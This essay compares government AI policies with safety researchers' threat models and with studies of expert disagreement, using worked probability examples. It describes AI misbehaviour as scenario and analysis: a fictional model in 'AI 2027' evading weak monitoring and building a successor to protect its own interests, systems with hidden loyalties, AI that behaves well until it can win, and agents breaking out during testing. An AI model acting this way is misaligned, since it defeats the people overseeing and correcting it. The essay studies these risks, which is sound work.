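The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) aims to make Europe a leader in AI. It includes two targets that, like Clifford's, are easy to check: building up to five "gigafactories" (computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each) and at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

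The EU also has the AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes duties on developers of frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk to society at large, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in revenue could be fined up to €900 million, which is hard to treat as a cost of doing business. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

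However, the Act applies mainly to models that developers put on the market. A model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside it, and self-improvement would start with such a model. The EU has also moved to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. That is reasonable, but the delay already makes it less likely that safety limits will be in place before a use becomes common, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

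### Conditions that defeat each other

The American plan requires the United States to lead. China's government has aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. They can't both succeed, and the conflict matters for safety if each will slow down only from a position of strength. Let g be the American lead in months. If each country slows down only when it is at least m months ahead, the two conditions are

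g ≥ m (United States) and −g ≥ m (China)

For any m above zero, at most one of these conditions can hold, so the two countries never slow down together. If each country instead requires only that it be no more than m months behind, the conditions become g ≥ −m and g ≤ m, and both hold whenever the gap is m months or less. For example, if the gap were four months and m were six, neither country would slow down under the first rule, but both could under the second. Trump's November remark that guardrails must not leave the country far behind is close to the second rule, while "unchallenged" dominance is the first.

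Britain's compact requires international agreement, but Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Boston Global Forum, *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Countries might reconcile the two positions by agreeing on common principles and each enforcing them at home. But most frontier developers are American, and in the United States companies currently police themselves, so Burnham may get an American signature without the government control he called for in September.

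Wide access also conflicts with keeping AI away from dangerous people. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promises AI that is both secure and "widely available to all". Companies can partly achieve both by offering models as a monitored service and cutting off users who misuse them. But that leaves the customers' countries dependent on a foreign supplier, which India and the EU want to avoid. Open-weight models would remove that dependence, but nobody can withdraw such a model from a terrorist who has obtained it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "real AI sovereignty", largely through American exports. However, the United States could cut off a country that relies on its chips and models, and its chip controls show that it is willing to refuse access.

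Europe's rules could likewise work against its plan to adopt AI quickly. A developer that found the AI Act too burdensome might release its best models in Europe late or not at all. If it instead followed the Act worldwide, Americans would get some of the protection their president opposes.

### The decisions by government

A blank cell means that the government has not said when something should happen or what outsiders should look for.

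| Government and text | Actor | Act | Deadline | Observable sign | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Action Plan | Federal agencies | Remove rules that slow AI, and keep the lead over China | | | Policy |
| US, Action Plan | Commerce Department | Test frontier models for national security risks | | | Policy |
| US, Accord | Six AI companies | Monitor their models, hire outside auditors and report to a board committee | | | Voluntary |
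| US, testing framework | Frontier developers | Submit models for government tests | Up to 30 days before release | | Voluntary |
| UK, Opportunities Plan | British government | Expand public computing for AI research twentyfold | 2030 | Computing capacity | Policy |
| UK, Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Agree on four guardrails | During 2027 | A signed compact | Proposal |
| UK, Manchester Compact | Developers | Disclose risks, report incidents and admit independent experts | | | Proposal |
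| UK, cyber security bill | Essential services | Report serious attacks | Within 24 hours | Reports to regulators | Bill, with fines |
| China, Global Action Plan | Governments, companies and international bodies | Share technology, assess risks and agree on standards | | | Declaration |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public AI services | Pass a security assessment and register | Before launch | Official list of registered services | Law |
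| EU, Continent Plan | Commission and member states | At least triple data centre capacity | Five to seven years | Data centre capacity | Policy |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of the largest models | Test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 | Reports to the Commission, and fines | Law, with fines of up to 3% of revenue |
| India, summit declaration | Countries that endorsed it | Spread access to AI resources and skills | | | Declaration |

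## Which decisions go wrong in safety researchers' threat models

Safety researchers write threat models as warnings, but each one also shows how the harm could be prevented, because at most steps somebody could act differently. Researchers disagree about which step matters most. Some would be much less worried if developers held back models they could not trust, and some want nobody to build superintelligence for decades. Others worry about AI that does exactly what it is told.

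### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. If such a system had flawed goals, it would have a reason to seek power over people, since power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

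Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below lists choices that his argument implies, since he was not writing about remedies.

| Premise | Probability | Who could break the chain, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Governments, by restricting the chips or research they need |
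| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Companies and customers, by using narrower tools that do the job |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers, by investing in alignment and testing, though nobody chooses how hard the problem is |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Developers, by holding back systems they have doubts about, and regulators, by making them |
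| The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | Governments and companies, by containing the systems after early failures |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nobody |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He considered all these numbers tentative, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

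The risk also depends heavily on later choices. If the first three premises were true, the remaining risk would be 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. Carlsmith thought developers might still decide not to use a flawed system at that point, and governments might still respond to early failures. Accidents have led countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening AI incident could similarly lead to recalls, new laws or a treaty.

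He saw three ways this correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from its failures. Safe methods might cost more than risky ones, so that careful developers fell behind. Or a system might behave well for years after its release, until rebelling was worth the risk. Better responses to warning shots would help with the first two problems, but not with a system that gives no warning while it waits. Withholding a model from customers is also not enough if it can break out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

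### When careful building is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than people and will probably succeed. They say current methods give researchers very little control over what such an AI would aim for, and that most of the things it could aim for would leave no room for people, so everyone would die.

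In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why hopeful stories don't reassure them. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A writer could fill a book with stories about how this happened, but the outcome would still be very unlikely unless something powerful was steering toward it. They think a future that is good for people is a similarly narrow target.

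Developers are trying to steer toward that target, while nobody is trying to steer toward purple whales. The comparison works only if developers' methods give them as little control as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Belrose and Pope think training gives developers a great deal of control. If they are right, the range of likely outcomes is much smaller than the range of possible ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a more careful company would not prevent catastrophe, because its methods would have to work the first time on AI that could kill everyone. For them, the decision that matters is whether to build superintelligence at all, and every country capable of building it has to decide not to. They are still conditional optimists. They believe that people can stop, that the future would then probably be wonderful, and that with much more time humanity could put itself in a good position to build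 superintelligence safely.

### A treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted the treaty this would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. It argues that extinction need not be certain to justify this, because even a 10% chance is unacceptable given that governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

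The draft has four main parts:

- **Training.** Countries ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that used about four times the limit.
- **Chips.** Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips, and inspectors track new ones. Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
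- **Research.** Countries ban research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.
- **Enforcement.** Members can use sanctions and export controls, and disrupt a project that goes ahead anyway.

A rough calculation shows how the limits fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, they would take

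10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years, to reach the ban. They would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks, so a small hidden cluster could carry out some training that should have been monitored. Better algorithms would make each of those operations more valuable, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. That may be the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas.

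Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused without making others stop. Their proposed treaty therefore requires nearly every government to agree or be kept from building advanced AI, and they acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They also admit that the treaty would give up useful technology, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more.

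### Two votes in AI 2027

The best-known threat model, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each model to help build the next. By October 2027, its model Agent-4 is making years of progress in weeks, and some of the company's researchers suspect that it is misaligned. They ask a committee of company leaders and government officials to stop using Agent-4.

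Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a decision that two members could have reversed by switching sides.

OpenBrain's fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-2, an obsolete model, does most of the work of monitoring them because the company can't justify paying more to run better monitors. China's leader, now frightened of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. December 2027 is probably the last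 month in which people could have regained control. Later decisions, such as letting Agent-5 into the armed forces, make things worse, but better ones would probably not have saved anyone by then.

Breaking this chain would require acting before the danger was proven. The committee members who vote to continue have real doubts about the evidence and face a competitor, so they are not reckless. But they needed to decide beforehand how much evidence would be enough to stop.

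A detailed scenario helps identify such moments but is a poor guide to how likely they are. Carlsmith worried that even his much more general argument was "a very specific way things could go". Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also wrote an ending in which the company slows down and humanity survives, but they did not recommend it because power ends up irreversibly concentrated in a few hands.

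### From Plan D to Plan S

The same group later wrote down what it would recommend. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which governments put off superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, explained to Lawfare in August 2026 that the United States had five main options, which he arranged by speed:

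- Plan D: race as fast as possible.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months, while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B: slow down for longer by also holding China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan A: agree with China on a slow and open approach to superintelligence, with each side able to check on the other.
- Plan S: shut it all down. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is a version of this.

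Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on *AI 2040*, had already used some of these letters in a similar scheme. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranked plans by how much political will they needed. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, and action by the American government one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. With almost no support, a small team inside a company would have to work with limited computing power, and much could depend on whether a few managers gave it enough chips.

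In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains that the two governments would start by taking control of new chip supplies, tracking down about 98.5% of existing chips and moving them to data centres that both could inspect. They would publish all research on how to train AI, though people's conversations with chatbots would stay private. They would raise a shared limit on capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable as the best human experts. Those models would work on alignment inside data centres designed to contain them even if they were hostile.

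Alexander also explains why the pause can't last forever. Treaties tend to collapse, the missing 1.5% of chips could eventually support a dangerous secret project, and better technology might one day let a university laboratory build what now takes a vast data centre. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that the models were aligned, governments would give AI the final say over decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people would still make ordinary policy.

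If the deal collapses after the world has built many more chips, the AI race could resume at a faster pace than before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, calls this danger "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that each tenfold increase in computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, which would mean a hundredfold increase makes it about nine times as fast. The plan therefore places new data centres where rivals could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

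In the scenario, little of importance happens until the United States reaches a deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks Congress should regulate American companies first, because China would be more likely to join a system that was already running. His colleague Lifland would go further and pause AI research immediately while negotiating. A reader commenting on the announcement of the scenario suggested that a government that came to believe superintelligence was close and dangerous might take over the AI companies instead, which voters might like better than a complicated treaty. A takeover would defeat one of Plan A's main aims, which is to spread power among many companies and countries.

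According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the people who wrote Plan A put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk without Plan A is 60%. The overall risk would then be 58% if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and 51% if it has a 20% chance. Kokotajlo is pessimistic mostly because he doubts the world will choose something like Plan A, and he is fairly optimistic about what would happen if it did.

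### Misuse by individuals and small groups

Kokotajlo ranks loss of control first among the problems he wants to solve, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses and, last, terrorists with biological weapons. Misuse gets much more attention in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also warns that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models.

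An attack succeeds only if several things go wrong. A developer releases a model that can give dangerous help, and its safeguards fail or the attacker removes them. The attacker then obtains the materials and makes a working weapon, and the authorities fail to stop the attack or contain its effects. Developers can interrupt this sequence early by testing models and withholding the dangerous ones. Later in the sequence, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments that have prepared for outbreaks can contain them.

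The number of developers matters a great deal here. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of releasing a model that attackers can misuse, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a model with weak safeguards (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. An attacker can choose the weakest model, so excellent safeguards at the other nine companies may achieve little. Screening DNA orders helps whichever model the attacker uses, provided that every supplier takes part.

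In the misuse threat model, the AI may be perfectly obedient, so aligning it more closely with its users would not help, and could make things worse if the user is a terrorist. Slowing down also would not stop people from misusing models that are already public. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce misuse because it would prevent more powerful tools from being built, but their treaty would deliberately leave existing AI in use.

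### When AI obeys the wrong people

The orders may also come from the head of an AI company or a president. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that anyone seizing power has so far needed many others to help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse illegal orders. If AI could do their work, a leader might not need them.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Developers or governments might build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, for example by making military robots obey whoever heads the government. Someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty, which could spread as those systems helped build their successors. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

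Each route has its own remedy. Developers and governments can require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even when their own leaders order it. Outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties if the developer gives them enough access to the model and its training. Developers can share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies instead of reserving them for a handful of executives, and armed forces can buy autonomous systems from different suppliers so that no single person controls them all. Developers and governments have to make these decisions before AI replaces many soldiers and officials, because a leader who no longer needs people's cooperation has less reason to accept limits.

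Kokotajlo shares this concern. He told Lawfare that a chief executive in perfect control of an army of superintelligences might be able to "puppet the United States government". He also imagined a chatbot with 100 million users that subtly favoured its owner's preferred candidate. In both cases, the developers would have solved alignment from their own point of view.

### Disempowerment without a rebellion

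*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a rebellious AI or a human plotter. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Businesses need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

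AI could weaken this dependence through many small choices. A firm replaces employees because its competitors have. A government that now raises most of its money from AI companies begins to care more about their wishes than about those of people who no longer pay much tax. People spend more time with AI-made culture, which changes what they want and how they vote. These changes reinforce each other, since companies that earn more can lobby for rules that favour further automation. Eventually, people might have too little influence to reverse these changes, or even to protect their own survival.

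No single decision in this chain looks like a mistake, so it is hard to say who should break it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI-generated income, keeping important decisions in human hands and using AI to help people defend their interests. A country that adopted these measures alone might fall behind its rivals, so some of the measures would need international cooperation.

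The argument is weakest where it infers that people who lose economic importance will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies pay them generously because they vote. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and it is uncertain whether voting would protect people as well if hardly anyone was needed to work or fight. The Plan A scenario would test this. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and most people depend on a citizens' dividend, which would keep them very comfortable as long as their governments went on paying it.

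### Where the remedies conflict

These researchers rank the dangers differently, and some of their remedies would undo each other. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient, while Kokotajlo wants developers to publish it. Publishing helps outsiders find flaws and stops one company from getting far ahead, but it gives useful knowledge to anyone with a hidden supply of chips. Similarly, sharing a powerful model among many organisations makes a coup harder but gives terrorists more places to steal it from.

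Their probabilities are also hard to compare. Carlsmith's 10% is for one kind of catastrophe by 2070, while Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. A person could accept both if they thought it unlikely that anyone would build it by 2070.

The table lists the main decisions, with a danger that each would leave largely untouched.

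| Threat model | Who must act | Decision | By when | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Developers | Hold back systems whose goals are in doubt | Before use, including internal use | People giving harmful orders to safe systems |
| Carlsmith | Governments and companies | Respond to early failures with recalls, laws or treaties | After the first serious failure | Systems that behave well until they can win |
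| Yudkowsky and Soares; Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then all other countries | Stop large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Before AI can automate AI research | Misuse of existing models |
| *AI 2027* | Company leaders and officials | Stop using a suspect model | Before it designs its successor | Concentration of power in the people who control AI |
| *AI 2027* | The US president | Accept a pause that both sides can verify | While people can still shut AI down | Misuse of existing models |
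| *AI 2040* | The United States and China | Track chips, publish research and limit capabilities together | Before AI can automate AI research | People's dependence on governments that no longer need their work |
| Misuse | All frontier developers | Test for dangerous abilities, and withhold models that cannot be made safe | Before each release, especially of open weights | Takeover by AI during testing or internal use |
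| Misuse | DNA suppliers and governments | Screen orders and prepare for attacks | Before capable models are widely available | Coups and gradual disempowerment |
| Coups | Developers, auditors and armed forces | Make AI obey the law, look for secret loyalties and divide control | Before AI replaces many soldiers and officials | AI that only pretends to obey |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments and voters | Keep important decisions in human hands, and share the income from AI | Before governments stop depending on people | Sudden takeover and terrorist attacks |

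## Where the two sets of conditions overlap

Optimists and safety researchers want many of the same decisions made, though often for different reasons. The table lists eight that recur in their writing. The second column lists optimists who have asked for the decision or whose arguments would fail without it. The third lists threat models in which the decision could help prevent the catastrophe, and researchers' plans that depend on it.

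| Decision | Optimists who need it | Threat models and plans that turn on it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Amodei; OpenAI; Google DeepMind; the US, British and EU governments | Carlsmith; misuse; coups, if tests can find secret loyalties |
| Withhold a dangerous model | Amodei; Altman; Christiano; Leike | Carlsmith; *AI 2027*; misuse; Yudkowsky and Soares, for any superintelligence |
| Admit outside evaluators | Amodei; Burnham; Narayanan and Kapoor | Coups; *AI 2040* and the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which both need inspectors |
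| Limit AI-led AI research | Amodei; Pachocki; Narayanan; Google DeepMind | *AI 2027*; *AI 2040*; Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Secure model weights | Amodei; the EU | Misuse; any slowdown, since a thief need not slow down |
| Coordinate with rivals | Amodei; Altman and Brockman; Hassabis; Burnham | *AI 2027*; *AI 2040*; Yudkowsky and Soares; gradual disempowerment |
| Prevent capture of power | Brundage; Amodei; Altman; Zuckerberg; LeCun | Coups; the slower ending of *AI 2027*; gradual disempowerment |
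| Share gains | Amodei; Altman; Acemoglu and colleagues; Brynjolfsson; India | Gradual disempowerment |

Amodei appears in every row. Yudkowsky and Soares appear in only three, because they want one very large decision, to stop developing advanced AI, and think smaller ones would achieve little without it.

### What both sides need

People who expect very different futures support testing, withholding, outside checks and a limit on AI-led research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) lists eleven points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third member of the *AI 2027* team. It grew out of a workshop that July, where people from both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

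They agree that alignment is unsolved and that evaluations often miss misalignment, so they think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They want independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, and governments to build enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also think that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI spreading through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its weaknesses by using it.

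Both groups expect AI to behave mostly like other technologies until strong AGI arrives, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if this happens within a decade, the results will not be normal at all. The three *AI 2027* team members gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

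One of their shared forecasts now looks doubtful. They thought that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because the remaining parts would limit the pace. Ten months later, Amodei described a sharp acceleration, which makes the decision about AI-led research more urgent for both groups.

The overlap extends to legislation. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block a model. He sees "many huge problems" with this power but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

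But they would use the power very differently. Amodei wants it so that development can continue safely, while Lifland wants it to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. Under the same law, a regulator who shared Amodei's view might block a model occasionally, and one who shared Lifland's might block every model above a certain level for years.

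Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build a society where people have that control. If they are right, coordination with rivals shouldn't wait until the domestic problems are solved.

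### What only one side needs

The benefits optimists promise depend partly on decisions that would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Drug regulators have to handle many more new medicines, companies have to offer models in many languages, and someone has to pay for poorer countries' access to chips. A world without these measures could still be safe, but it would fall short of what the optimists describe.

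The American government and Amodei also need the United States to stay ahead of China. Under Plan A, the two countries would instead give up the race together. According to Rodriguez and Cox, growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown.

Only the safety researchers need governments to track nearly all advanced chips, and only Scher and colleagues need a ban on some kinds of research. Narayanan and Kapoor need neither, because they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to slow progress. If they are wrong, they will need some of the same controls, and a system for inspecting chips takes years to set up.

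Optimists disagree with each other about securing model weights. LeCun wants strong models to be open, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for leaks than count on preventing them. Yet a company cannot withhold a dangerous model if someone can steal it. Developers could publish the weights of safer models and guard the rest, but they would first have to agree on which models are dangerous.

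### What neither side has settled

Hardly anyone says in advance what evidence would be enough to make them stop. Amodei has not said, and neither had the committee in *AI 2027* when it voted to keep using Agent-4. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team said in their Asterisk statement that they were developing measures to distinguish between their two futures early. Such measures would help, as long as somebody also decided what to do about a worrying result.

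Many of these plans give governments more power over AI, and a head of government could abuse that power. Neither Amodei's defined procedure for blocking models nor AI that refuses to help with a coup would be much use against a government that ignored the procedure and trained its own AI to obey.

None of the eight decisions concerns the welfare of AI systems. Yet 57% of the experts surveyed in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. If they are right, some AI systems could fare badly even if AI turns out well for people.

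### What studies of the disagreement found

Koçak and colleagues examined a much larger set of arguments, from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and sorted the premises behind them into current or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final choice. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, but fewer than 10% of their facts and forecasts.

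On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and judged that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on some other disagreement:

| Type of root disagreement | Average share |
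|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 4.0% |

Facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments, so speakers relied on facts far more often than they disagreed about them. This is fairly good news because research can test some claims about causes, and we will eventually see whether the forecasts were right, whereas people who want different things may have to bargain. In the jobs debate, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements.

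These figures describe the guests of one podcast, and some of the arguments are old. Ten speakers made the most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but the heads of the leading AI companies no longer say that. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared them with summaries written by language models rather than with the interviews. They also did not check the later classification of the disagreements.

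Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the opponents talked to each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were experts in the subject. The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it.

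The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart.

The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that AI had dangerous autonomous abilities, including the ability to resist shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of their disagreement was about later developments, such as when AI would far surpass people, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, and how well society would respond.

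Two other results make the groups seem closer. When the question covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their forecasts depended on what they expected people to do, even though they were asked for a single number.

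The institute chose only 22 participants, and chose them because they disagreed, so the exact figures matter less than how little the gap narrowed. Researchers in other fields also report mixed results when they work with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and most of the others said it was complicated.

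People may also disagree about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* describes a similar divide between people who follow a chain of reasoning to its conclusion and people who want to see the problem demonstrated first. The essay is based on impressions rather than data, but it suggests why incidents might persuade people who were not persuaded by essays.

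Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives and might escape control. Despite this split, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which means that many experts who think the risks are overstated still want researchers to be concerned about them.

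Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. In the survey, 63% of participants had little or no knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find power and self-preservation useful. But the correlation between knowing this term and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants a short text on the subject, their opinions hardly changed. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, so the percentages may not be representative.

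### The arithmetic of many conditions

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion, so refuting one doesn't refute the other two. Yampolskiy makes a single argument whose parts depend on each other. Across the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47.

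The number of conditions matters much more when all of them must hold. If a good outcome requires n independent conditions, each with probability p, its probability is pⁿ. For eight conditions at 0.9 each, such as the eight decisions in the first table, that gives

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Someone could be confident about every item on the list and still expect failure. But if any one of n independent safeguards is enough, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For two safeguards at 0.7 each, that gives

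1 − 0.3² = 0.91

Each side tends to treat the other's outcome as the one that needs many steps. An optimist can read Carlsmith's six premises as six chances to avert a catastrophe. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, when a single mistake could be fatal. Both arguments rely on the fact that an outcome requiring every step to happen can be prevented by one failure. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps cannot show which side is right, because that depends on whether AI and institutions allow people to recover from mistakes.

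The number of steps also depends on how finely an author divides the argument. Suppose someone splits a condition with a probability of 0.9 into three parts and gives each part 0.9. The product drops to 0.73, even though the condition is the same. To keep the product at 0.9, each part would need a probability of about 0.965.

Most real plans combine the two structures. Suppose a good outcome has eight requirements, each protected by one safeguard with a 70% chance of working. The chance that all eight hold is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Adding a second independent safeguard for each requirement raises it to 47%, and a third raises it to 80%. Developers therefore have good reason to both train a model carefully and restrict what it can do, as Google DeepMind proposes.

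All of these figures assume independence, but fierce competition could lead a company to cut back on testing, security and outside access all at once. Suppose competition is equally likely to be mild or fierce. When it is mild, each of the eight conditions has a 0.99 chance of holding and each of the two safeguards has a 0.9 chance of working. When it is fierce, the chances fall to 0.81 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.7, but the combined results change:

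| How the conditions are related | All eight conditions hold | At least one of two safeguards works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Competition affects them all | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| They always succeed or fail together | 0.90 | 0.70 |

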